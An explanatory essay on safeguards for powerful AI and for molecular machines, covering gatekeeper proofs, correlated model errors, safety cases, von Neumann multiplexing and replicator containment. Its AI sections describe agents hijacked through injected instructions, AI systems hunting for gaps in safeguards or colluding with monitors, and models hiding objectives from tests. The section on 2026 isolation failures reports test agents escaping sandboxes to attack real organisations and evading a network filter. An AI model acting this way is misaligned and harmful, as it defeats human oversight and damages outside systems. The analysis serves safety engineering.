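The best-funded attempt to put these ideas into practice is probably Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade people that powerful AI should operate only through a *gatekeeper*, which would allow an action only if it came with an acceptable proof.

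In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained why he had stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought general-purpose AI would soon have many of the necessary skills. He had already thought that probably no applicant would succeed. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to software tools for modelling and proof.

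ARIA later cancelled a planned round of funding for AI in physical systems, though existing projects continued. The programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, says that progress in AI had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available." A gatekeeper protects people only from AI that has to pass through it, so it can't stop a criminal from running a dangerous model that anyone can download. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became director.

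| | Plan of early 2024 | Thesis of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | Runs critical systems under guarantees | Helps people model and verify critical systems |
| £18 million | Training specialised AI | Tools for modelling and proof |
| First applications | Physical systems and industry | Cybersecurity |
| Wider goal | Agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers | A society better able to withstand attacks and accidents |

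The new thesis says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. It keeps the mathematical tools, and it keeps certified controllers for physical systems as a longer-term aim. But its first targets are the kinds of programs and protocols that engineers have verified before. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified *firewall* (a program that controls which messages may enter a network) to protect power grids and water systems that communicate over the internet. In 2026 ARIA invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components, and others to attack them.

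The change of direction doesn't show that guaranteed safe AI is impossible. ARIA gave up the gatekeeper plan mainly because AI advanced faster than expected and agreement looked unlikely, and it reports no experiment in which the mathematics failed. But the programme hasn't shown that the approach works for a powerful, general AI system either. A verified firewall wouldn't show this, because its specification is short and doesn't mention human biology or persuasion, so it doesn't depend on the premises that critics doubted most.

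Ammann acknowledges that people will still have to examine the specifications and assumptions carefully. She also leaves open how much AI can help, because this depends partly on how reliable and well-intentioned the systems turn out to be. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

### Proving things about the software around a model

A more modest aim is to prove something about the ordinary software that connects the model to the world, and leave the model itself unverified. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with leaders and specialists in AI, security and government. The participants ranked permission systems for AI agents third in importance among ways to improve AI security, and formal verification of security properties ninth. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from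 its recommendations.

Suppose an office assistant built on a language model can read a company's files and send email. It must not leak confidential files. The model can't do either task directly. It has to ask a small program, the gate, which follows three rules:

1. At the start of a session, the gate's flag is down.
2. Before the model receives a confidential file, the gate raises the flag.
3. The gate sends an email outside the company only if the flag is down.

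No rule lowers the flag during a session, so once the model has read a confidential file, rule 3 blocks every outside email until the session ends. This holds whatever the model writes, even if an attacker has taken control of the model through instructions hidden in a web page. The proof works like the one about the motor controller whose last instruction capped the speed.

The gate must treat everything the model writes after reading the file as confidential. Checking each email for secrets would not be enough, because the model could rephrase a confidential figure or hide it in the first letters of each line. Engineers call this approach *data-flow* control. Any note the model saves after reading the file must keep a confidential label in later sessions. Otherwise, the model could read the note while the flag is down and send its contents to anyone.

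The proof assumes that somebody labelled the files correctly and that the gate is the only way out. A kernel like seL4 can help ensure the second condition by isolating the model's software from the network, though the model might still leak information through the timing of its actions. The gate must also check the flag and send the email in one uninterrupted step, because otherwise the flag could change in between. A similar gap let a slow Enactor install an old plan in DynamoDB.

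Strict rules also block harmless work. An assistant that has read one customer's contract can no longer answer a supplier's email about parking. The company will probably add an exception, such as letting an employee approve the reply. The proof then shows only that somebody approved it, perhaps after reading a summary the model wrote.

Proofs about permissions and data flow don't make the model's answers true. Suppose engineers have proved that a hospital's assistant can read only one patient's record and can send dose suggestions only to the nurse. If the right dose is 5 milligrams and the assistant suggests 8, the proof still holds. It doesn't cover whether the dose is correct, because that depends on the patient's body, which the software doesn't describe.

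Engineers can add a rule against doses above 10 milligrams, like the limit on the morphine pump. The rule would block a suggested dose of 50 milligrams but not one of 8, even if 8 is wrong for this patient. The gate could reject every wrong answer if a program can check answers completely, as it can with a sorted list or a formal proof. To reject every wrong dose, the gate would need a reliable model of how this patient will respond to the drug.

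## Layered safeguards and safety cases for powerful AI

The gate around the hospital's assistant can't catch every wrong dose. One remedy is to have a second AI system check the first. Drexler made a general argument of this kind in *Engines of Creation*:

1. An AI system can have many parts.
2. Some parts can check the work of others.
3. If the parts differ enough in design, one will catch the mistakes that another makes.
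4. Engineers can therefore build a trustworthy AI system even if they can't fully trust any single part.

The first two premises are easy to accept now, because companies already run groups of AI agents and use models to grade one another's answers. The third is the argument for design diversity. Knight and Leveson published their evidence that separately written programs do not fail independently in the same year as Drexler's book, and AI-written programs have since shown the same pattern. Many groups of agents also lack the diversity Drexler had in mind, because their members are copies of one model.

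### Models that agree on the wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would agree a third of the time if they chose at random. They agreed 60% of the time. In a set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, two models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% by chance.

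Even unrelated models would agree on wrong answers fairly often, because some wrong options are tempting. But more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than weaker ones, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. An engineer who used company names to judge whether models were independent would have counted these two as separate checkers.

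Shared errors do the most damage when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge. Each judge accepted an answer only if it matched the judge's own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted mistakes they would also have made. They underrated more accurate models because they sometimes rejected those models' correct answers.

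*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model answered 90.5% correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 reached only 84.3%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Manrique and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that majority voting does not help. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was about ten percentage points more accurate than the average model, even though it gave the weakest model, at 57.7% accuracy, as much influence as the strongest. But if 15 models with these accuracies had failed independently, the majority would have been wrong only about 2% of the time. The actual vote was wrong roughly eight times as often.

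### How many opinions fifteen models are worth

The *correlation* between two models' errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose that each of N models has errors with variance σ², and that every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is then

σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N.

For n independent models it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voters:

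n = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, measured average correlations of 0.37 and 0.54 in two groups of five different models. If 15 models were equally correlated, the group would be worth

15/(1 + 14 × 0.37) ≈ 2.4 independent models

in the first case and

15/(1 + 14 × 0.54) ≈ 1.8

in the second. As N grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so even a million models would be worth no more than 2.7 or 1.9. The beta-factor model sets a similar limit on spare parts.

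The formula includes only pairs, which can be misleading. Suppose a system faces four equally common types of attack, and a designer can choose between two sets of three monitors, A, B and C.

| Attack | Monitors that miss it, first set | Monitors that miss it, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | A, B and C | None |
| Type 2 | A | A and B |
| Type 3 | B | A and C |
| Type 4 | C | B and C |

In both sets, each monitor misses half of the attacks and both monitors in any pair miss a quarter, as if they were independent. Three independent monitors would all miss one attack in eight. In the first set, all three miss one in four, while in the second, every attack is caught by at least one monitor. A tester who compared the monitors only two at a time could not tell the sets apart.

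Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general and measures how often every model in a group fails on the same problem. On 330 open-ended mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. Voting, or any other method that picks one of the models' answers, would get those 17 problems wrong, so its accuracy could not exceed 94.8%. With so few cases, the true rate of shared failure is uncertain, and Chen gives a range of 3.0% to 8.1%.

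### Where combining models works

Combining models helps most when their errors can cancel, as when one model overestimates a quantity and another underestimates it. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked five small models from different developers to estimate quantities in physics, geography and population to the nearest power of ten. The average of the five was off by 1.45 powers of ten, compared with 1.80 for the best single model. Averaging several answers from one model reduced the error by only about 6%, because a single model tends to repeat its own error. On questions with one right answer, a vote among the same five models scored 2.5 percentage points below the best of them.

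Giving better models more weight also helps. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of events on a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Formulas that combined the models' answers using weights learned from 160 earlier questions made better forecasts than any single model. Learning these weights requires a record of questions with known answers, which nobody has for an accident that must never happen.

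A diverse group of models can beat a group with higher average accuracy. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example in which models averaging 72% accuracy reach the right answer together, while a group averaging 81% fails because nearly all its members make the same mistake. Chen likewise found that, among groups of equal quality, different models did better than repeated answers from one model.

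Disagreements can also help locate errors, as in back-to-back testing. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built a system that finds the step where the models' reasoning diverges and has another model judge that step. In tests with small models, it beat majority voting by about 3.2 percentage points on average. It can't catch a wrong step that every model takes, because their reasoning doesn't diverge there.

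A system with a safe state can be stricter and act only when all its checkers agree. In the Colombian test, all 15 models were right on 95 questions, all were wrong on five, and they were divided on 205. Requiring unanimity would have left at least two-thirds of the questions unanswered, with at most five wrong answers among the other 100. The best model alone answered everything and got 29 wrong. A few of the hardest questions depended on a document the models had not received, so some of the shared failures came from a flaw in the test. Even so, Drexler's third premise holds only in a weak form. Diverse checkers catch many of one another's errors, but far fewer than they would if they failed independently.

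### Faults that search for a gap

If a safeguard stands between a capable AI system and its goal, the system may look for a way to defeat it, unlike a cracked diode, which does not look for the one pulse length that every computer will misread.

Suppose three safeguards each stop 99 out of 100 harmful actions. If they fail independently, one harmful action in a million gets past all three. Now suppose they share a blind spot that covers one in 10,000 possible plans. A fault that produces plans at random will hit the blind spot about once in 10,000 tries. An AI system that keeps trying different plans has a 63% chance of finding it within 10,000 attempts, and can then use it every time.

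If a system is good at searching for gaps in its safeguards, the important question is whether any gap exists. The safeguards' failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to this. Littlewood and Rushby asked assessors to estimate the probability that a simple monitor has a gap.

Defenders have an advantage too, because every blocked attempt is a warning. If they stop an agent after its first attempt, its chance of success is only one in 10,000. But if 1,200 agents each make one attempt before anyone reacts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 11%, and that agent may be able to tell the others.

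AI systems used as safeguards might also cooperate with the system they are supposed to check. Drexler's later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* argues that collusion becomes harder as the systems' knowledge, situations and roles become more diverse and adversarial. For example, an auditor whose task is to expose another system's mistakes has little reason to hide them. Critics reply that very capable systems might still gain more by cooperating with one another than by serving people. Kim and colleagues found that the errors of models from different companies became more alike as the models improved, which is a further reason for caution. But models can share errors without sharing goals, so this evidence doesn't settle the dispute.

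### The isolation failures of 2026

Developers often rely on isolation as the outermost safeguard, which should keep an agent from reaching real systems whatever it tries during a test. In 2026 this safeguard failed at two leading AI companies.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, and described the events in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August. The test's design assumed that the agents were isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its own investigation that about 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

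The agents came from one company and worked on the same test, so the incident provides little evidence about collusion between diverse and adversarial systems. But a safety argument based on treating them as 1,200 separate risks would have been badly wrong.

According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April. The company had configured the tests incorrectly. Such a mistake can lead to common-cause failure, because it can remove the barrier for every agent in the same test.

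Both companies then cut back their riskiest work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, however, an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to a company account reported by Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause in work that let its most capable models use tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

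Both July incidents happened in tests where the models' task was to attack computers, so they don't provide a failure rate for ordinary use. They are still strong evidence against any safety argument that simply assumes isolation will work.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe its three main elements in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence consists of test results and other established facts, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A useful case also lists the doubts that could defeat it.

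Suppose a developer claims that an agent under test can't harm outside systems. The argument is that harm would require three safeguards to fail:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't reach outside networks | Engineers tried every route they knew and failed | Someone may configure the real test differently |
| A monitor reports any attempt | It caught all 300 staged attempts | The agent may try something unlike the staged attempts |
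| Staff can stop the agent in time | They responded to practice alarms within four minutes | Nobody may be watching at night |

The 300 staged attempts support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the monitor misses fewer than one in 100 attempts of the same kinds. The argument should also address the possibility that all three safeguards depend on one computer, because an agent that gained control of it would defeat them together.

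Lee and colleagues explain why safety cases are harder to write for AI than for aircraft or reactors. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification and can list most of its hazards, whereas developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Assessors often lack a fixed standard of correct behaviour, so they have to argue that the system is no worse than an existing one, which may never have passed a formal assessment. An organisation may also build its product on another company's model, and if that model changes without notice, the old test results may no longer apply.

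Safety cases have failed in older industries too. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people who prepared the Nimrod's case had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork to confirm this. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them short and easy to understand.

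AI developers face the same temptation, since they usually want to release the model they are assessing. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since 24 February 2026, relies on Risk Reports, which have a similar purpose to safety cases. Semafor reported that the new version also dropped the company's promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, so an unfavourable report need not stop development.

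Outside reviewers could make it harder to start with a conclusion and write the safety case to fit it. Lee and colleagues suggest that government bodies or accredited third parties check each case. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

### What behavioural tests can support

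A single success in a test is enough to show that a model can do something. Tests can also estimate how often a model makes a certain kind of error under stated conditions, and a bad result can justify holding the model back. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

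Good results are much weaker evidence that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides an objective during tests can leave the same record as one that never had it. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has such an objective. If such a model would always behave well in tests, a clean record leaves the chance at 5%, however many tests there are. If the tests would expose half of such models, a clean record lowers it to 2.6%. How much a clean record lowers the chance depends on how well these models can hide, which the assessor cannot learn from the record itself.

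Examining a model's internal activity may help detect deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which detectors caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, such a detector would catch nearly all of the 100 deceptive answers in a million, but it would also flag about 10,000 honest ones, and someone would have to check every flagged answer. Independent assessors generally lack the access to run these detectors, and evaluators inside the companies would do better only if they could inspect the models' internals. Even with that access, Seth and Sankarapu do not consider the methods mature enough to show that a model has no hidden objective.

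No current evidence supports a claim that a powerful general AI system is free of hidden objectives, or that layered safeguards would contain a system that had them with a failure rate close to aviation's. To measure that rate, testers would need a representative sample of the strategies the system might use against the safeguards, but they can include only strategies that they or the AI systems helping them have thought of. Guaranteed safe AI would avoid this problem only where someone can write the specification and model the system's surroundings.

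## Reliable molecular machines and safeguards for self-copying ones

Drexler wanted molecular machines, like powerful AI, never to cause even one serious accident. The machines' parts would be so small that heat or a single particle of radiation could disrupt them. Some of the machines would also copy themselves, so a rare fault could spread.

### What exists in 2026

Researchers can already build with molecules and single atoms. In *DNA origami*, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, hundreds of short DNA strands fold one long strand into a chosen shape about 100 nanometres (a ten-thousandth of a millimetre) across. Chemists have made molecular motors that turn when they absorb light, and three pioneers of molecular machines shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Physicists can also move atoms with the tip of a scanning probe. Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer spelled "IBM" this way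 in 1990, using 35 xenon atoms.

Drexler's *assembler* would be a programmable machine that builds complex objects by bonding atoms or small molecules in chosen places. Nobody has built an assembler or a *nanofactory*, a box in which huge numbers of small fabricators would work together. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) describes a tabletop nanofactory that would weigh about 10 kg and make 4 kg of diamond-like products in three hours. One fabricator placing a million atoms a second would need over a billion years to make a gram, so the design has about 2 × 10¹⁷ fabricators.

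### Heat, misplaced atoms and radiation

Heat makes every molecule vibrate, which can shake a small part loose. The chance that one vibration has enough energy to push a part past its latch is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy required and kT is the typical energy of thermal motion. If a part vibrates a trillion times a second and E is 20 kT, it slips about 2,000 times a second. If E is 100 kT, the figure Phoenix uses, the part would almost certainly not slip in the lifetime of the universe.

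Vibration can also put an atom in the wrong place. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Drexler's argument that atoms in strong materials are either bonded or not, so each step "either succeeds perfectly or fails completely." Small inaccuracies therefore don't accumulate as they do in ordinary machining, but a step can still fail. A fabricator in Phoenix's design builds a block of about 1.4 billion atoms. If it misplaces one atom in a trillion, about one block in 700 contains a mistake.

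Many such mistakes would be harmless, but the design can tolerate few serious ones. The factory would store each faulty block inside itself and permanently stop using the fabricator that made it. Phoenix considers this acceptable if mistakes are not much more common than radiation damage, which he expects to affect about one fabricator in ten million during each three-hour cycle. The fabricators could therefore make no more than about one harmful mistake in 10¹⁶ placements. If they made many more, the factory would need a way to discard bad blocks and keep the fabricators working.

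### Von Neumann's multiplexing

If all the parts are unreliable, the voters are too. The mathematician John von Neumann addressed this problem in lectures published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. His method, *multiplexing*, never depends on a single wire or voter:

1. Replace each wire with a bundle of, say, 1,000 wires that should all carry the same bit. The bundle represents 1 if nearly all its wires carry 1, and 0 if nearly all carry 0.
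2. Replace each logic gate with 1,000 copies. Each copy takes one randomly chosen wire from each input bundle.
3. Restore the result. Split every output wire into three, shuffle them all, and feed them in threes to 1,000 majority gates.

Suppose 1% of the wires in each bundle are wrong and every gate gives the wrong output 1% of the time. When both inputs to an AND gate should be 1, its output will be wrong if either input is wrong or the gate itself fails, so about 3% of the output wires are wrong. In the restoring stage, a majority gate receives at least two wrong inputs only about 0.26% of the time. Its own failures add about 1%, so about 1.3% of the wires are wrong after restoration, down from 3%. The circuit can therefore run for any number of steps if it restores the bundle after each one.

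The shuffling in step 3 is essential because without it, a majority gate could receive three copies of the same wire and would just repeat that wire's value.

Restoration fails if the gates are too unreliable. If a fraction x of the wires are wrong and each majority gate gives the opposite of the right output with probability ε, the fraction wrong after restoration is

x′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3x² − 2x³).

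Consider a bundle that is almost evenly split, with x slightly below one half. Voting multiplies the correct side's small lead by 3/2, while gate failures multiply it by 1 − 2ε. The lead grows only if

(3/2)(1 − 2ε) > 1,

which means that ε must be less than 1/6.

| Failure probability of each gate | Wrong wires after many restorations |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03% |
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 15% | 31% |
| 17% | 50% |

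If each gate errs 17% of the time, the bundle ends up evenly split between 0s and 1s and carries no information, however many wires it has. Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller proved in 1991 that no other arrangement of three-input gates can tolerate an error rate above 1/6 in circuits where each gate's output goes to only one other gate.

When gates fail less often than the threshold rate, larger bundles make errors much rarer but require many more components. Von Neumann worked through an example with another type of gate, for which his method's threshold was about 1.1%. If each gate failed 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires gave a wrong or unclear signal 2.7% of the time. With 10,000 wires, this fell to 1.6 times in ten billion. These figures assume that gates fail independently, so a voltage drop that disturbed half of them at once could still corrupt the whole bundle.

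### A computer that worked around its defects

If engineers know which parts are defective, they need far fewer spares. In the 1990s, Hewlett-Packard built an experimental computer called Teramac largely from rejected chips. James Heath and colleagues reported in *Science* in 1998 that Teramac had about 220,000 defects, which affected 3% of its components. Only 217 of its 864 main chips were free of defects, but on some tasks it ran a hundred times as fast as a good workstation.

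Teramac's chips contained logic and wiring that software could connect in many ways. A separate computer arranged the components into small test circuits with known answers. When a circuit gave a wrong answer, the computer retested that circuit's components in other combinations until it found the defect. It recorded the defects in a database, and the software that laid out each new program avoided them.

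Testing and rerouting work well for permanent manufacturing defects if there are enough spare connections and the computer running the tests is reliable. They don't correct a bit that flips once during a calculation, and a part that breaks later causes errors until somebody runs the tests again. Molecular machines would probably need testing and rerouting for defects, and some form of voting or checking for temporary faults.

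### Proofreading in DNA

DNA tiles are small pieces of DNA whose edges stick only to matching edges. In a well-designed mixture, they assemble themselves into a crystal with a chosen pattern. A tile should attach only where two of its edges match, but a tile with only one matching edge sometimes stays long enough for neighbouring tiles to lock it in place. In 2004, Paul Rothemund, Nick Papadakis and Erik Winfree grew a triangular fractal pattern from DNA tiles, and 1% to 10% of the tiles attached incorrectly.

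Winfree and Renat Bekbolatov had proposed a form of proofreading that replaces each tile with a block of four. The inner edges of the four tiles match only one another. If a wrong tile attaches, the next tile in the block can't match all its neighbours, so growth slows there and the wrong tile has time to fall off. Growth can continue without a pause only if a second mistake follows the first. If single mistakes occur 1% of the time and are independent, double ones should occur about 0.01% of the time.

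In 2019, Damien Woods, David Doty and colleagues reported experiments with 355 kinds of tile in a design that included proofreading. Fewer than one tile in 3,000 was wrong, an error rate at least thirty times lower than in 2004. The experiments also used a different kind of tile and better starting structures, so proofreading may not account for all of the improvement. At one error in 3,000, a structure of 10,000 tiles would still contain about three errors.

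### Spare fabricators in a nanofactory

Phoenix's design deals with radiation by adding spare fabricators. It uses Drexler's estimate that radiation has up to a 3% chance per year of damaging a cubic micron of small machinery (a cube 1,000 nanometres wide). A fabricator is a cube 200 nanometres wide, with 1/125 of that volume, so its chance of damage is about 0.024% a year.

The fabricators work in groups of nine. Eight of them supply one block each, a small crane joins the eight blocks into a larger one, and the ninth fabricator is a spare. Nine of these groups form a larger group, again with one spare, and the pattern continues for four levels. A group fails when at least two of its nine members fail. There are 36 pairs of members, so if each member fails with a small probability q, the group fails with probability about 36q².

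| Unit | Chance of failure in a year |
|---|---|
| One fabricator | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Group at level 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Group at level 2 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Group at level 3 | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Group at level 4 | 3 × 10⁻³⁵ |

The factory needs all of its roughly 3.5 × 10¹³ level 4 groups to work, yet its chance of failing within a year is only about 10⁻²¹. With only three levels, the chance would be 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, or 7% if the damage rate doubled. Phoenix chose four levels because the factory would then fail only about once in 100,000 years even with ten times as much damage. The spares add about 60% to the mass of the fabricators. Like multiplexing, the arrangement has a threshold. Adding a ninth member makes a group more reliable than its individual members only if each member fails less than 3.2% of the time.

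Even a nanofactory that is highly reliable over a year would produce some defective blocks. During one production cycle, radiation would damage about ten billion fabricators or the blocks they were making. Neighbouring fabricators would have to make replacements, so a product that needs every block, such as another nanofactory, would take an extra cycle.

The calculation assumes that radiation hits are independent and far apart. Phoenix acknowledges that one particle could destroy several adjacent fabricators, and says the layout would have to change if shielding didn't prevent this. The factory has no spares above level 4, where two groups and a control computer form a production module. If an event disabled each module on average once in 10¹⁵ years, the factory's 1.8 × 10¹³ modules would give it a 1.8% chance of failing each year. As with the bridge, a rare shared event would matter far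 more than independent failures. The calculation also leaves out design faults.

### Would the fabricators work at all?

The British physicist Richard Jones raised more basic doubts in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. He accepts that molecular machines are possible, since living cells are full of them, and he finds no obvious errors or broken physical laws in *Nanosystems*, Drexler's technical book of 1992. But he thinks that scaling down ordinary mechanical engineering will be much harder than its supporters expect. At this size, surfaces stick together strongly and random jostling, or Brownian motion, never stops. He also objects that many vital components have no worked-out design, and that nobody has shown how to get from today's technology to the first fabricator.

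Phoenix addresses some of these problems. The nanofactory would operate in a sealed space containing a vacuum or thin inert gas, which avoids some of the trouble Jones expects in ordinary surroundings. Strong latches would resist thermal motion, and ridged surfaces would reduce the area over which blocks could stick to a crane. But Phoenix does not specify the fabricator itself, and instead assumes that someone has already built a reliable one and asks what a factory could do with it.

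In the discussion under Jones's post, Phoenix argued that for many applications the specific chemistry matters less than being able to engineer systematically with strong, all-or-nothing bonds. Philip Moriarty, a physicist who moves atoms with scanning probes, disagreed. He expected surface physics to cause problems in every proposed system, and pointed out that nobody had demonstrated even one of the assembly steps in *Nanosystems*. Researchers have since used probes to exchange individual silicon and tin atoms on a surface, but this is still very far from building a machine part.

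Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reply to the objection that one hidden flaw could make a whole design worthless. They use an example from Drexler, a machine with five essential subsystems and ten possible designs for each. If each design has an independent 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works for every subsystem is

(1 − 0.5¹⁰)⁵ = 0.995.

This is a good answer to someone who finds a flaw in one motor or pump, but a weak answer to Jones, because surface forces and Brownian motion could affect all ten designs. If there is a 20% chance that such a problem rules out every option for at least one subsystem, the chance of a workable machine drops to about 80%. All the designs could also fail because the first fabricator is too hard to make.

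### Three copies of the instructions

People worried most about *replicators*, machines that would build copies of themselves. In an example quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler imagines one made of a billion atoms that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. If all the copies do the same, there are about 69 billion after ten hours. A replicator that could build its copies from natural materials might keep multiplying outside human control, a scenario known as "grey goo".

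Drexler proposed several safeguards. Replicators could carry repeated copies of their instructions and correct any differences, stop after a set number of generations, or depend on artificial nutrients. Researchers could also keep early experiments in sealed miniature laboratories that let out information but no matter and that destroy their contents if anyone tries to open them.

Drexler, in *Engines of Creation*, explains the correction of instructions with an example about repairing damaged DNA. A machine compares three strands and changes any letter that differs from the other two. Suppose one letter in a million has mutated in each strand. The repair goes wrong at a particular position if two strands have the same wrong letter there. There are three possible pairs of strands, each with a 10⁻¹² chance that both letters have changed. DNA has four letters, so two changed letters match one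 time in three:

3 × 10⁻¹² × 1/3 = 10⁻¹².

This is Drexler's figure of one in a million million. The chance that all three strands change alike, leaving no disagreement for the machine to notice, is far smaller:

10⁻¹⁸ × 1/9 ≈ 10⁻¹⁹.

A replicator could use the same method when it copies its own instructions. But its instructions contain many letters, and the population makes many copies. Suppose each machine has 100 million letters of instructions and repairs them once per generation.

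| Copies compared | Chance of a wrong repair, per letter | New faulty machines after ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁻¹² | 6.9 million |
| 5 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 |
| 7 | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.000009 |

Most of the faulty machines would stop working, and seven copies would make even one faulty machine very unlikely. So if mutations are independent, Drexler is right that comparing enough copies makes uncorrectable errors extremely rare.

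Suppose a replicator reads each letter once and uses that reading for all seven of its offspring's copies. If it misreads one letter in a billion, all seven copies will contain the same mistake, so comparing them won't reveal it. With 100 million letters, about one new machine in ten would be faulty, however many copies it carried. The replicator should therefore read its own copies independently, and a different mechanism should check the result. A damaged checker could still pass its fault to every later generation.

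The calculation does not apply to deliberate redesign. A person who wants a different replicator can write the same new instruction into all seven copies. Because the machine checks only that the copies match, it will protect the new instruction from mutation as well as it protected the original.

### Counters and artificial nutrients

A counter that stops replication after 20 generations limits the descendants of one machine to about a million. But if one counter in a million sticks, a population of that size will probably contain a machine that can keep copying itself. Faults in most machines reduce output, but a machine with a stuck counter makes more machines with the same fault. The average reliability of the counters therefore matters less than the chance that even one fails in a machine that can still copy itself.

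Biologists have tested bacteria that depend on artificial nutrients. Removing a microbe's ability to make a natural nutrient is an unreliable safeguard, because the microbe may find that nutrient in its surroundings or regain the ability through mutation. In 2015, Alexis Rovner and colleagues altered *E. coli* so that several essential genes worked only if the bacteria received a synthetic amino acid. They grew about 10¹¹ cells and found none that could survive without the amino acid. The same year, Ryan Gallagher and colleagues combined several genetic safeguards and reported that fewer than 1.3 cells in 10¹² escaped them.

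Both results are much better than the usual US guideline, which allows one survivor in 100 million. But a 10,000-litre industrial tank can hold about 10¹⁶ bacteria.

| Escape rate | Survivors from one tank |
|---|---|
| US guideline, 1 in 10⁸ | 100 million |
| Upper limit from 10¹¹ cells with no escape (95% confidence) | 300,000 |
| Gallagher's limit, 1.3 in 10¹² | 13,000 |

The last two rows give upper limits, and the true numbers may be much lower, even zero. An escaped cell would also have to find food and compete with wild bacteria. Still, the experiments were too small to show that no cell would escape from a full tank.

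Bacteria are an imperfect guide to artificial replicators. Evolution has made them good at surviving mutations and exchanging genes, while an engineer could design a replicator that stops working after almost any change. But nobody has built such replicators and tested them in large numbers, so the best available measurements come from bacteria.

### Keeping the instructions outside

The American computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed a *broadcast architecture*, in which the machines carry no complete instructions for copying themselves. A central computer sends each step to all of them at once. In one of his designs, the assemblers float in a liquid and receive the steps as pressure pulses, ten million times a second. The copying stops if the pulses stop. A machine that escapes has no instructions to follow, and a random mutation can't easily supply a program of many millions of steps.

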